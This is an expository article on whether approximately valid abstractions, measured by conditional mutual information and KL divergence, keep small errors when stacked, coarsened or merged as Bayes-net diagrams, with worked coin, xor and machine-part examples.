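# Do approximately valid abstractions stay valid when they are combined?

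## What it means for an abstraction to be approximately valid

An abstraction is a smaller description of a system that people use in place of a detailed one. A weather map leaves out the molecules of the air, and a simple epidemic model keeps only the number of people infected. An abstraction is valid for a given prediction if the detail it leaves out would not improve that prediction. Most abstractions in use are only approximately valid, and people usually combine them by summarising summaries, joining models of neighbouring parts or running simplified simulations for thousands of steps. Whether the small errors stay small when abstractions are combined is a question for information theory, and it has come up separately in quantum physics, causal modelling, machine learning and the theory of agents.

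The classic example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed box, whose full state is the position and velocity of every molecule. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two chunks of such a gas that are some distance apart, each far larger than a molecule. Either chunk alone gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Once someone knows the temperature, the molecules in one chunk are of almost no further help in predicting those in the other. The paper applies the same reasoning to 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. Someone who has watched 999 of the rolls can predict the last one better than a newcomer can, but only because those rolls reveal the bias, so the advantage disappears if the newcomer is told the bias.

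### Conditional independence and its violation

Write A for the detail that the summary leaves out, B for the summary, and C for whatever someone wants to predict. The summary is exactly valid when A and C are independent given B, which means that for all values of the three variables

P(a, c | b) = P(a | b) · P(c | b).

An equivalent condition is P(c | a, b) = P(c | b), which means that once B is known, also knowing A does not help predict C. Information theorists then say that A, B and C form a Markov chain.

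To measure how badly the condition fails, they use the conditional mutual information. It rests on the entropy H, the average uncertainty about a variable in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The conditional mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about C that A brings to someone who already has B:

I(A;C|B) = H(C|B) − H(C|A,B).

The conditional mutual information between A and C given B is never negative, and it is zero exactly when A and C are independent given B. When it is small but not zero, Sutter (2018), in *Approximate quantum Markov chains*, calls the three variables an approximate Markov chain.

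Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of four kinds of coin, with chances of heads of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Someone draws a coin and flips it twice. Let A be the first flip, C the second, and B a note of whether the coin leans towards heads or tails. The exact bias would be a perfect summary, and B is a cruder one. If B is "heads", the bias is 0.6 or 0.9 with equal chance, so each flip comes up heads with probability 0.75. The two flips are still slightly dependent, because a first head makes the 0.9 coin more likely.

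| Two flips of a heads-leaning coin | True probability | Probability if the flips were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.585 | 0.5625 |
| Heads, tails | 0.165 | 0.1875 |
| Tails, heads | 0.165 | 0.1875 |
| Tails, tails | 0.085 | 0.0625 |

The conditional mutual information is the average, under the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two columns:

0.585 · log₂(0.585/0.5625) + 2 · 0.165 · log₂(0.165/0.1875) + 0.085 · log₂(0.085/0.0625) ≈ 0.0099 bits.

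Tails-leaning coins give the same figure by symmetry, so I(A;C|B) is about 0.0099 bits. Without the note, the two flips have 0.085 bits of mutual information, so a one-word note about the lean removes almost nine tenths of the dependence.

The error depends on which discarded detail counts as A. Suppose A is a record of 999 earlier flips instead of one. With that record, we can be almost certain whether the coin is a 0.6 or a 0.9, and the uncertainty about the next flip falls from 0.811 bits to 0.720. The same note now has an error of 0.091 bits, nine times as much. A claim that an abstraction is approximately valid therefore always needs to specify what is being predicted and which discarded detail the abstraction is compared against.

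For ordinary variables, I(A;C|B) is also an average. It is the mutual information between A and C at each value of B, averaged over those values (Fawzi and Renner, *Quantum conditional mutual information and approximate Markov chains*, 2014). The average can be low even when the error is large in a few cases. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which a coin of entirely unknown bias is flipped 1,000 times and then 1,000 times again. They ask how well the second batch predicts the median of the first, which is whichever side came up more often. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, and nearly all of it comes from coins whose bias lies within about 0.03 of one half. For those coins, which make up about 6 percent of the possibilities, the median is close to a fair coin flip, while for the rest the prediction is almost certain.

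A summary can be numerically close to a good one and still be a bad summary. Wentworth and Lorell's post *Natural Latents The Math* compares the bias of a die with the average frequencies over all its rolls. After 1,000 rolls the two are nearly equal. But the last decimal places of the frequencies fix the exact count of every face, so anyone who has the frequencies and 999 of the rolls can work out the missing roll by subtraction. If the die is close to fair, I(A;C|B), here the information the other rolls give about the missing one once the summary is known, is zero when the summary is the bias and nearly 2.6 bits, the whole uncertainty of a roll, when it is the frequencies.

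In the gas example, the post says that the two chunks are very nearly, but not exactly, independent given temperature and pressure. A commenter objected that even this depends on the observer. If one side of the box was once colder than the other, deterministic physics preserves traces of that history in the motions of the molecules, and an observer with unlimited computing power could find correlations between the chunks that no physicist can follow. The objection seems right, but it weakens the claim less than it first appears to, because conditional independence is a property of a probability distribution, and the distribution in a physicist's model already reflects what the physicist can keep track of.

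### Three ways to compare distributions

An approximate abstraction replaces a true distribution P with a simpler one, Q, so its error is some measure of the gap between them. Three measures are common, and they differ in how errors combine when one approximation follows another.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected extra cost, in bits, of predicting data from P with the model Q:

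D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

KL divergence is not symmetric. If a machine part fails once in 100 uses and a model treats failure as impossible, the divergence from truth to model is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to an event that occurs. The divergence from model to truth is 0.0145 bits.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. It equals the largest gap between P and Q in the probability of any event, and it never exceeds 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

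JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and cannot exceed one bit, which it reaches only when P and Q have no possible outcome in common. For the two columns of the coin table, the KL divergence is 0.0099 bits, the total variation is 0.045, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.0024 bits.

The triangle inequality is the property to look for when chaining approximations. It holds when the distance from P to R is at most the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R. Total variation and the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence both satisfy it. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves this for the square root and notes that the divergence itself is not a metric when there are two or more possible outcomes.

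KL divergence can violate the triangle inequality badly. Suppose P is the distribution for the earlier part that fails once in 100 uses. An engineer's model Q puts the failure rate at one in 10,000, and a simplified version of Q, called R, puts it at 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The divergence from P to Q is 0.052 bits and from Q to R is 0.0085 bits, so each step looks harmless. But the divergence from P to R is 0.92 bits, about fifteen times their sum. In total variation, the two steps measure 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the distance from P to R is their sum, 0.01.

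Pinsker's inequality connects the two scales. With the divergence in bits, it reads

total variation ≤ √(½ · ln 2 · D(P‖Q)) ≈ 0.59 · √D(P‖Q).

(Sutter states it as √(2D) because he uses natural logarithms and a norm twice as large as total variation.) In the coin example, the bound is 0.059 and the true value is 0.045. Because of the square root, making the guarantee on total variation ten times tighter requires a KL error a hundred times smaller. No general bound holds in the other direction. The distributions P and R for the machine part differ by only 0.01 in total variation, but their KL divergence grows without limit as R moves closer to certainty.

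### The error as a distance from a valid model

So far I(A;C|B) has been a measure of leftover information. It is also a KL divergence between two specific distributions, and this second reading is what lets people treat it as an approximation error. Draw a triple (a, b, c) from the true distribution, throw c away, and draw a replacement from P(c | b), using the summary alone. The new triples follow the distribution P(a, b) · P(c | b), under which B is an exactly valid summary. The divergence from the true distribution to this one is the average of

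log₂ [ P(a, b, c) / (P(a, b) · P(c | b)) ].

Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by P(b), and it becomes P(a, c | b) / (P(a | b) · P(c | b)). That is the ratio between the two columns of the coin table, and its average logarithm is I(A;C|B). So

I(A;C|B) = D( P(a, b, c) ‖ P(a, b) · P(c | b) ).

For a heads-leaning coin, the true chance of a second head is 0.78 after a head and 0.66 after a tail. The resampled version uses 0.75 in both cases, which introduces an error of 0.0099 bits per pair of flips.

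No valid model is closer to the truth than the resampled distribution, if closeness is measured by KL divergence from the true distribution P. *Robustness of quantum Markov chains* (Ibinson, Linden and Winter, 2006) sets out the proof. Let Q be any distribution under which A and C are independent given B. Then D(P‖Q) is the sum of I(A;C|B), which does not depend on Q, and three KL divergences that compare P with Q on B alone, on A given B, and on C given B. KL divergences cannot be negative, so D(P‖Q) is smallest when all three are zero. This happens when Q has the same distributions of B, of A given B, and of C given B as P, which makes Q the resampled distribution.

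A small I(A;C|B) therefore guarantees that some exactly valid model is close to the actual distribution, and Pinsker's inequality implies that the two assign similar probabilities to every event. This guarantee can fail for quantum states, which is one reason physicists use recovery maps, operations that rebuild a lost part of a system from its neighbour.

### Why combinations matter, and how they can turn out

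Much of the recent interest in combining such errors comes from agent foundations, the part of AI safety theory that studies how goal-directed systems represent the world and act on it. Two agents can make identical predictions using different internal variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent's concept is guaranteed to be a function of another's. The two could be a person and an AI system, or an old scientific theory and its successor. Their answer concerns natural latents, which are hidden variables that satisfy certain independence conditions. They note that the interesting cases usually meet those conditions only approximately, so a theorem that required them to hold exactly would cover very little.

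The proofs make this harder because they chain many such conditions together. In the method set out in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, each premise is a diagram whose arrows show which variables each variable depends on directly. Its error is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the one the diagram implies. For a diagram in which B points to A and to C, that error is I(A;C|B). Every step of a proof merges or rewrites diagrams and has to include their errors in the result. The accumulated error can grow quickly. *Natural Latents The Math* calls its own general bound "somewhat unimpressive" because it increases with the number of parts in the system. For the 1,000 rolls, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two large observations, which should give a much better bound. Some links in the theory still lack any bound of this kind. In *Alfred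 Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood described work with Jeremy Gillen on whether a noisy natural latent always has a deterministic counterpart that is almost as good, but they had not yet found a proof.

People build on approximate abstractions in four main ways. They summarize a summary, as when an engineer reduces a gas to its temperature and a colleague passes on only "hot" or "cold". They coarsen a variable by merging some of its values. Merging the biases 0.6 and 0.9 into "leans towards heads", for example, gave a perfect summary an error of 0.0099 bits. They combine two abstractions, such as a model of the left and middle of a box and a model of the middle and right. And they repeat an approximation over time, feeding the output of a simplified simulator back in as its next input.

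At best, errors shrink when abstractions are combined, as they may in a process where the influence of past states fades quickly. Often the best possible result is that they add up, which can be good enough, depending on how error is measured. If each of a hundred steps has a KL error of 0.01 bits and these errors add, the total is 1 bit, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation by 0.59. Converting each step's error to total variation before adding gives a bound of 5.9, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1.

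Errors can also grow by a bounded factor. The error of the conclusion is then at most λ times the sum of the premises' errors, where λ is a fixed number called the relaxation factor. Even if λ is large, accurate enough premises will still give an accurate conclusion. In an error blowup, no such λ exists. In the machine part example, the combined KL error was fifteen times the sum of the separate errors, and the ratio can exceed any limit if failures are rarer and the final model is more confident. In total variation, the combined error of the same two steps is never more than the sum of their separate errors.

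## Stacking summaries of the same data

The simplest way to combine abstractions is to summarize a summary. Someone who wants to predict a target Y from data X computes a summary L₁ from X, then a shorter summary L₂ from L₁ alone, and so on up to Lₖ. Each layer may discard information that would have helped predict Y. The total loss is exactly the sum of the losses at each layer, provided the target stays the same and each layer is computed only from the one below it.

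### The additive law

Write L₀ for the data X. The loss at layer i is I(Lᵢ₋₁;Y|Lᵢ), the information about Y that the layer below could still give to someone who has Lᵢ. The error of the whole tower is I(X;Y|Lₖ), the information that the original data could still give to someone who has only the top summary. The law is

I(X;Y|Lₖ) = I(X;Y|L₁) + I(L₁;Y|L₂) + … + I(Lₖ₋₁;Y|Lₖ).

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information, which counts what X and a summary L together reveal about Y in either order:

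I(L;Y) + I(X;Y|L) = I(X;Y) + I(L;Y|X).

If L comes from X, the last term is zero, because someone who has X learns nothing more about Y from L. So

I(X;Y|L) = I(X;Y) − I(L;Y).

By the same argument, each layer's loss is I(Lᵢ₋₁;Y) − I(Lᵢ;Y). When the losses of all layers are added, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving I(X;Y) − I(Lₖ;Y), the error of the tower. *Signal Enhancement as Minimization of Relevant Information Loss* (Geiger and Kubin, 2012) states this result for chains of signal-processing systems and credits it to earlier work by Plumbley on neural networks.

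The total loss depends only on the data and the top summary, so extra layers between them do not add to it. It also cannot exceed I(X;Y), however many layers there are.

Suppose X consists of three independent fair bits and Y consists of noisy copies of them. Copying independently flips the first bit with probability 0.01, the second with probability 0.40 and the third with probability 0.45. A bit with flip rate p carries 1 − h(p) bits of information about its copy, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The first layer drops the third bit, and the second layer drops the second bit.

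| Summary | Bits it keeps | Information about Y | Loss at this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | all three | 0.955 | |
| L₁ | first and second | 0.948 | 0.007 |
| L₂ | first | 0.919 | 0.029 |

The two losses sum to 0.036 bits, the difference between 0.955 and 0.919. Each layer discards a full bit of X, but very little of that bit is information about Y.

KL errors add in a tower because every layer predicts Y with the true conditional probabilities given its own summary. The errors are therefore all averages over the same distribution, and the logarithms inside them add. In the machine part example, two small KL errors combined into a much larger one because the second was an average over the engineer's model, in which failures are a hundred times rarer than in reality. The additive law does not cover someone who predicts badly from a good summary.

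### Noise, order and continuous data

The layers can also be noisy. The proof requires only that a summary adds no information about Y once the layer below is known. This remains true if a layer mixes in fresh noise that is independent of the data and the target jointly. Suppose a third layer flips the one remaining bit with probability 0.1. The information about Y falls by 0.413 bits to 0.506, and the tower's total error rises to 0.449 bits, again exactly the sum of the layers' losses.

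Noise does break a similar law for the total information lost, H(X|L), which counts every lost detail of X, whether or not it matters for Y. *Information Loss in Static Nonlinearities* (2011) proves that this total loss adds along a chain of deterministic functions, and notes that conditional entropy does not add this way in general. For example, let L₁ be X with a random coin flip attached, and let L₂ remove the flip. The second step loses one bit, H(L₁|L₂) = 1, but L₂ still contains all of X. Neither step loses information about Y, so the law for a fixed target still holds.

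The sum can overstate the error if a layer has access to more than the output of the layer below. If L₁ scrambles a single bit with random noise and L₂ also has access to that noise, L₂ can undo the scrambling. L₂ can also recover the bit if it has access to the original data.

*Information Loss in Static Nonlinearities* points out that the order of operations also affects how much information is lost. Suppose X is −1 or 1 with equal chance. Taking the absolute value and then adding 3 always gives 4, so one bit is lost. Adding 3 first gives 2 or 4, and taking the absolute value then loses nothing. The losses from the two steps add in either order, but the loss from each operation can depend on when it is applied.

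With continuous data, the subtraction in the proof also requires I(X;Y) to be finite. This restriction matters because deterministic systems with continuous inputs usually transfer an infinite amount of information, according to *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems* (2013). The loss about a particular target can be finite even when the total loss is infinite. Geiger and Kubin study principal component analysis, which compresses data by keeping only the directions in which the data vary most. Dropping the other directions loses infinitely many bits in total, but the loss about the signal can be zero if the signal lies entirely within the directions kept.

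### Sufficient statistics and the information bottleneck

A summary with zero loss is a sufficient statistic for Y, and a minimal sufficient statistic is the simplest such summary. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) explains that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, which led to a method that tolerates some loss. In the three-bit example, every value of X gives a different prediction for Y, so a sufficient statistic must keep all of X. If we accept an error of 0.036 bits, we can drop two of the three bits.

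The method is the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, introduced to define which features of a signal are relevant. Their example is speech. A transcript contains far less information than the sound wave but keeps the words, so it is a good summary for someone who wants the words. The method looks for a summary L, possibly a noisy one, that minimizes

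I(X;L) − β · I(L;Y).

The first term measures how much of the data the summary retains, and β sets the penalty for losing information about Y. At β = 0, the best summary puts every value of X into a single category, and it becomes more detailed as β grows.

Older theories of lossy compression require the user to choose a measure of distortion in advance, but in the information bottleneck, the choice of target Y determines the measure. The distortion from representing a value x by a summary value l is the KL divergence from P(y|x) to P(y|l). Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) point out in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* that the average distortion is I(X;Y|L). The bottleneck therefore balances the size of a summary against the same error that adds up in a tower.

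Slonim and Tishby built a tall stack of such summaries from text. *Agglomerative Information Bottleneck* starts with a separate category for every value of X and repeatedly merges the pair whose merger loses the least information about Y. The loss from each merger is the probability of the new category times the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two old categories' predictions for Y, with each prediction weighted by how common its category was. For the four kinds of coin in the previous section, merging the biases 0.6 and 0.9 loses 0.046 bits about the next flip, and merging 0.1 and 0.4 loses the same amount. Together, these losses make up the 0.091 bits found in that section for someone with a long record of flips.

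In one of Slonim and Tishby's experiments, X was a string of characters from two online discussion groups, one on atheism and one on religion, and Y was the group it came from. There were 5,765 different strings. Merging them into 50 categories took 5,715 steps, which together lost only about 0.1 percent of the information about Y. The next 44 mergers, down to six categories, lost roughly another 10 percent. The number of layers in a tower is therefore a poor guide to its error. Slonim and Tishby suggest watching for a jump in the information lost per merger, as a sign that the remaining categories are meaningful.

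A neural network that classifies images is also a stack of summaries. The image is X, the correct label is Y, and each hidden layer summarizes the layer below it. Tishby and Zaslavsky score each layer by its size and by how much information about Y it loses from the layer below. Higher layers cannot recover information that a lower one has lost. If some connections skip a layer, the summary at that level has to include whatever they carry.

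This way of explaining deep learning is controversial. *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) cites work by Saxe and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that some prominent results depend on a particular setup and do not hold in general. The dispute is about what networks learn, so it does not affect the additive law, which holds for any chain of layers whatever they learn.

In practice, nobody knows the true distribution of images and labels, so the losses have to be estimated from a sample. Under the bound that Tishby and Zaslavsky cite, I(L;Y) can fall below its estimate by on the order of K·M/√n, where K is the number of values of the summary, M is the number of values of the target and n is the number of examples. The bound does not depend on the number of possible values of X. It is weakest for detailed summaries near the bottom of the tower, where a finite sample can make almost any detail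 look informative.

### Whether the best summaries stack

The additive law gives the error of any tower, but a tower may not contain the best summary of each size. The best one-page summary of a book may include something that the best ten-page summary omits, and then nobody can write the one-page summary from the ten-page one alone. When the best summaries do form a tower, information theorists call this successive refinement.

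Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, prove that the best summaries stack if X and Y are jointly Gaussian, if both are binary, or if Y is a function of X. Their numerical examples suggest that stacking can fail in other cases. They compare the problem to teaching, where a simplified account can be ideal for a beginner but include things an advanced student has to unlearn. They measure the failure by how much information about X the coarser summary must contain that the finer one does not. In their examples, this amount was typically ten to a hundred times smaller than the information the system processed. This suggests that building summaries in stages need not waste much, but the examples were small, so it is unclear whether the same holds for large networks.

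### Coarsening the observations or the latent

Many models use a latent, or hidden, variable, such as the bias of a coin, to explain observations. A latent L mediates between two observed variables X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given L, and the mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|L).

Coarsening an observed variable can never raise this error. If f(X₁) is a temperature reading rounded to the nearest degree, then

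I(f(X₁);X₂|L) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|L),

because rounding X₁ cannot create information about X₂. Coarsening the latent is riskier. Suppose g merges some values of L. Then

I(X₁;X₂|g(L)) ≤ I(X₁;X₂,L|g(L)) = I(X₁;L|g(L)) + I(X₁;X₂|L) ≤ H(L|g(L)) + I(X₁;X₂|L).

The first step holds because observing L as well as X₂ can't make X₁ harder to predict. The equality is the chain rule, and the last step holds because the information gained about L can't exceed the uncertainty that remains about it. Wentworth and Lorell use this last step in a lemma for adding a nearly determined variable to a diagram. Coarsening the latent therefore raises the error by at most H(L|g(L)), the information the coarsening discards.

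The error can rise by this full amount. Let L be a fair bit and let X₁ and X₂ be exact copies of it. Given L, the copies are independent, so the mediation error is zero. If g discards L, then H(L|g(L)) is one bit, and so is the error, because each copy determines the other.

In other cases the bound is very loose. Replacing the four coin biases with a note of which way the coin leans discards one bit, but it raises the error for two flips from zero to only 0.0099 bits. The intermediate bound in the derivation, I(X₁;L|g(L)), is 0.091 bits, because a single flip reveals little about which of the two coins with that lean produced it. If X₁ and X₂ are long batches of flips, each batch identifies the coin almost perfectly, and the error approaches the full bit.

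The possible increase in error also grows with the number of observed variables. For n variables, the mediation error is the conditional total correlation, which is the sum of the variables' separate entropies given L minus their joint entropy given L. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* notes that with an empty latent, this is the total correlation of the variables themselves. For n copies of one fair bit, it is n − 1 bits. In general, applying the two-variable argument to each new variable in turn shows that coarsening L to g(L) raises the error by at most (n − 1) · H(L|g(L)).

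Coarsening a latent can also reduce the error. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent coin flips and L records whether they match. Given L, each flip determines the other, so the mediation error is one bit. Discarding L reduces the error to zero.

### Summaries made for different targets

The additive law requires every layer to have the same target. In *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem*, Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz (2017) study towers in which each layer has its own target. If X is a fair bit and the targets are noisy copies of it, the best summaries still stack, as long as higher layers do not need more information than lower ones.

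For other targets they do not. In Yang and colleagues' counterexample, X has two independent parts. The first layer's target is the first part, and the second layer's target is the second part. The smallest summary for the first target contains no information about the second part, so the second layer cannot recover its target from that summary. If both parts are fair bits and each layer has to preserve its target fully, the first layer must keep two bits instead of one.

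Keeping both summaries side by side avoids this problem, but even then the combination can fail completely. Let X and Y₁ be independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let Y₂ be X xor Y₁, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. On its own, Y₁ has nothing to do with X. Y₂ is also independent of X, because it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X is. An empty summary therefore has zero error for each target. But Y₁ and Y₂ together determine X, so for the pair the empty summary loses a full bit:

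I(X;Y₁) = 0, I(X;Y₂) = 0, I(X;Y₁,Y₂) = 1.

This is an error blowup because each separate error is zero but the combined error is one, so no multiple of the separate errors can bound it. A one-time pad in cryptography works the same way, since neither the key nor the encrypted message alone reveals anything about the original.

The chain rule for several targets, which Geiger and Kubin also state, shows where the bit goes. For any summary L computed from X,

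I(X;Y₁,Y₂|L) = I(X;Y₁|L) + I(X;Y₂|L,Y₁).

The last term is the loss about Y₂ for someone who already knows Y₁. A summary designed for Y₂ alone does not control this loss.

There is a simple limit on the damage. Let A be a summary of X with error ε₁ for Y₁, and B a summary of X with error ε₂ for Y₂. Someone who keeps both has a joint error of

H(Y₁,Y₂|A,B) − H(Y₁,Y₂|X) ≤ H(Y₁|A) + H(Y₂|B) − H(Y₁,Y₂|X) = ε₁ + ε₂ + I(Y₁;Y₂|X).

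The extra term measures how much the targets still depend on each other once X is known. If they are two measurements of X with independent noise, the term is zero and the joint error is at most the sum of the separate errors. In the xor example, anyone who knows X can work out either target from the other, so the term is one bit and the bound is exact.

The xor example also shows why noise in a tower has to be jointly independent of the data and the target. Let the target be Y₂, let L₁ be empty, and let L₂ be noise that equals Y₁. This noise is independent of X and, separately, of Y₂. Both layers then have zero loss, but given L₂, the data still provide a full bit of information about the target.

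A designer who expects to need both targets can treat the pair (Y₁,Y₂) as a single target from the start. The additive law then applies to every layer, but in the xor case a lossless summary must keep all of X.

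## Deriving new independences from approximate ones

The error of a tower of summaries is easy to calculate because each layer depends only on the layer below. Most arguments about abstractions don't have this layered structure. Someone accepts several conditional independences, perhaps because tests on data support them, and derives another that nobody has tested. The derived independence holds exactly if the accepted ones do. But tests on data can only support approximate independence, so the derivation needs its own error bound.

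### The relaxation problem

Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, call this the relaxation problem. They study it for databases, where a typical rule is that the postcode determines the city and the city determines the country. If both rules hold exactly, the postcode determines the country. Real tables contain typing errors, so suppose that for a random row, the postcode leaves 0.02 bits of uncertainty about the city, and the city leaves 0.01 bits about the country. Then

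H(country|postcode) ≤ H(city|postcode) + H(country|city) = 0.03 bits,

because the uncertainty about the country cannot exceed the uncertainty about the city and country together.

Suppose that several independences, the premises, imply another, the conclusion, whenever they hold exactly. The error of each independence is its conditional mutual information. The implication relaxes if there is a finite number λ, the relaxation factor, such that the conclusion's error is never more than λ times the premises' total error. The factor may depend on the implication but not on the distribution. The same definition covers rules in which X determines Y, such as "the postcode determines the city", because the error of such a rule, H(Y|X), equals the conditional mutual information I(Y;Y|X).

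A rule called contraction is the simplest example. If A is independent of B, and A is independent of C given B, then A is independent of the pair (B, C). The chain rule for mutual information says that

I(A;B,C) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B).

The left side is the conclusion's error and the right side is the sum of the premises' errors, so contraction has a factor of 1, and no smaller factor would work. The equation also covers two rules in the reverse direction. If A is independent of (B, C), then A is independent of B alone, and of C given B. Neither term on the right can exceed the total, so these rules also have a factor of 1. All of this still holds if every statement is also conditional on a further variable. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, traces these rules, the semigraphoid properties, to the statistician Dawid.

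Contraction fails without "given B" in its second premise. In the xor example from the previous section, X is independent of Y₁ and of Y₂ separately, but Y₁ and Y₂ together determine X.

A longer proof can have a factor above 1 because it may use the same premise several times. Suppose A and B each determine Z. If A and B are independent given C, then C must determine Z too, since any information that A and B share has to be in C. The approximate version is

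H(Z|C) ≤ H(Z|A) + H(Z|B) + I(A;B|C).

Now suppose that A and B are also independent given D, that C and D are independent given E, and that A is independent of E. By the same argument D determines Z, and since C and D both determine Z, so does E. But A and E are independent and both determine Z, so Z must be a constant. Adding up the errors of the four steps gives an inequality that Kenig and Suciu use as an example:

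H(Z) ≤ 3·H(Z|A) + 2·H(Z|B) + I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D|E) + I(A;E).

The coefficient is 3 because the proof uses one premise, that A determines Z, three times. Kenig and Suciu checked by computer that neither the 3 nor the 2 can be lowered in a proof that uses only Shannon's inequalities. Under these standard inequalities of information theory, adding a variable never lowers entropy, and conditional mutual information is never negative.

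Every implication that follows from Shannon's inequalities has a finite factor. Kenig and Suciu's general upper bound for n variables is (2ⁿ)!, which is about 21 trillion for four variables. This is too large to be of much use for calculating errors, but it does rule out unbounded error amplification for a given n.

### Independences read off a directed graph

The factors are much better if the premises come from a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows never form a loop. When the variables are listed in an order that agrees with the arrows, the basic premises are that each variable is independent of all earlier variables given its parents, which are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it. A network with n variables therefore has n basic premises.

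A procedure called d-separation finds the other independences that follow. A and B are independent given C if every trail between them is blocked, where a trail is any path along the arrows in either direction. A variable in the middle of a trail usually blocks it if that variable is in C. The exception is a variable where two arrows of the trail meet head to head, which blocks the trail unless it, or something downstream of it, is in C. For example, a power cut and a broken bulb can each make a lamp go dark. The two are independent until someone sees that the lamp is dark, after which ruling out one makes the other more likely.

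Kenig (2021), in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation*, proved that every independence derived by d-separation has a factor of 1, meaning that its error is at most the sum of the errors of the diagram's basic claims. This bound is tight, because contraction is one such derivation and its error can equal the sum.

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* uses an assembly line as an example. Let X₁, X₂, X₃ and X₄ be the state of a product after each of four steps, with the diagram X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄. The diagram ignores anything that affects several steps at once, such as a day of power cuts, so its claims hold only approximately. By d-separation, X₁ should be of no help in predicting X₄ once X₂ is known. The error of this conclusion is

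I(X₁;X₄|X₂) ≤ I(X₁;X₃,X₄|X₂) = I(X₁;X₃|X₂) + I(X₁;X₄|X₂,X₃) ≤ I(X₁;X₃|X₂) + I(X₁,X₂;X₄|X₃).

The last two terms are the diagram's errors at X₃ and X₄. If each is 0.01 bits, the conclusion's error is at most 0.02 bits.

There is also a short general proof. Let P be the true distribution and Q the one that the diagram implies. The KL divergence from P to Q, written D(P‖Q), equals the sum of the errors of the basic claims. In Q, A and B are exactly independent given C. Ignoring all other variables cannot increase the divergence, and I(A;B|C) is the smallest divergence from P to any distribution with that independence. So I(A;B|C) is at most D(P‖Q), the sum of the errors.

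### Combining several diagrams

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gives an error bound for each of its rules for merging diagrams. One of these, the joint independence rule, covers n variables that are each nearly independent of all the others together. If the errors are ε₁, …, εₙ, the variables are jointly independent with an error of at most ε₁ + … + εₙ. We can leave the largest error out of this sum, because the chain rule adds up the joint error one variable at a time, and the first variable, which we can choose to be the one with the largest error, adds nothing. For n copies of one fair bit, this tighter bound gives the n − 1 bits found in the previous section.

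The Frankenstein rule is more general. Suppose two diagrams describe the same variables, and one ordering of the variables agrees with the arrows of both. We can then build a new diagram by taking each variable's incoming arrows from either diagram. Its error is at most the sum of the errors of the two originals.

One example is contraction, with the variables ordered A, B, C. The left diagram has arrows from A and B to C, but none between A and B. The right diagram is the chain A → B → C. The merged diagram takes B's incoming arrows from the left diagram and C's from the right.

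| Variable | Left diagram | Right diagram | Merged diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no arrows in, error 0 | no arrows in, error 0 | no arrows in, error 0 |
| B | no arrows in, error I(A;B) | arrow from A, error 0 | no arrows in, error I(A;B) |
| C | arrows from A and B, error 0 | arrow from B, error I(A;C\|B) | arrow from B, error I(A;C\|B) |

In the merged diagram, A has no arrows, so A is independent of (B, C) with an error of I(A;B) + I(A;C|B), as before. The rule works because the KL error of any diagram splits into one term per variable, and the merged diagram takes each variable's term from only one of the originals. No term is negative, so the merged error cannot exceed the sum of the two original errors.

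The bound can be tighter if each diagram's error is known separately for each variable. Suppose ten diagrams over ten variables each have an error of 0.01 bits, spread evenly over the variables. Adding up the diagrams' total errors bounds the error of a merged diagram by 0.1 bits. Adding up only the terms that the merged diagram uses gives a bound of 0.01 bits.

The shared ordering is essential. The diagrams A → B and B → A both hold exactly for any two variables. If we could take A's incoming arrows from the first and B's from the second, we would get a diagram with no arrows and wrongly conclude that any two variables are independent.

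The stitching rule joins diagrams of neighbouring systems. For example, one diagram might describe a control system and another its environment, with both including the sensors and actuators. The rule requires that the two systems interact only through these shared variables. Without this premise, the systems could influence each other through a channel that neither diagram includes, even if both diagrams were perfect. As with the Frankenstein rule, one ordering must agree with both diagrams. No shared variable may have parents among the control system's own variables in one diagram and among the environment's own variables in the other. The error of the joined diagram is then at most the sum of the two diagrams' errors and the error in the premise. If these are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005 bits, the joined diagram's error is at most 0.035 bits.

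The remaining rules, called bookkeeping rules, derive a weaker diagram from a single stronger one. Adding an arrow without creating a loop never increases the error, nor does merging two variables into one. The original list also allowed reordering the variables within any group in which arrows connect every pair, provided that this created no loop, but the post now acknowledges that this rule is wrong. For example, reversing the second arrow in the chain A → B → C gives A → B ← C. If all three variables are copies of one fair bit, the chain holds exactly, but the new diagram requires A and C to be independent, so its error is one bit. Reordering is safe if no arrows enter the group from outside, and the post's main example needs only this case.

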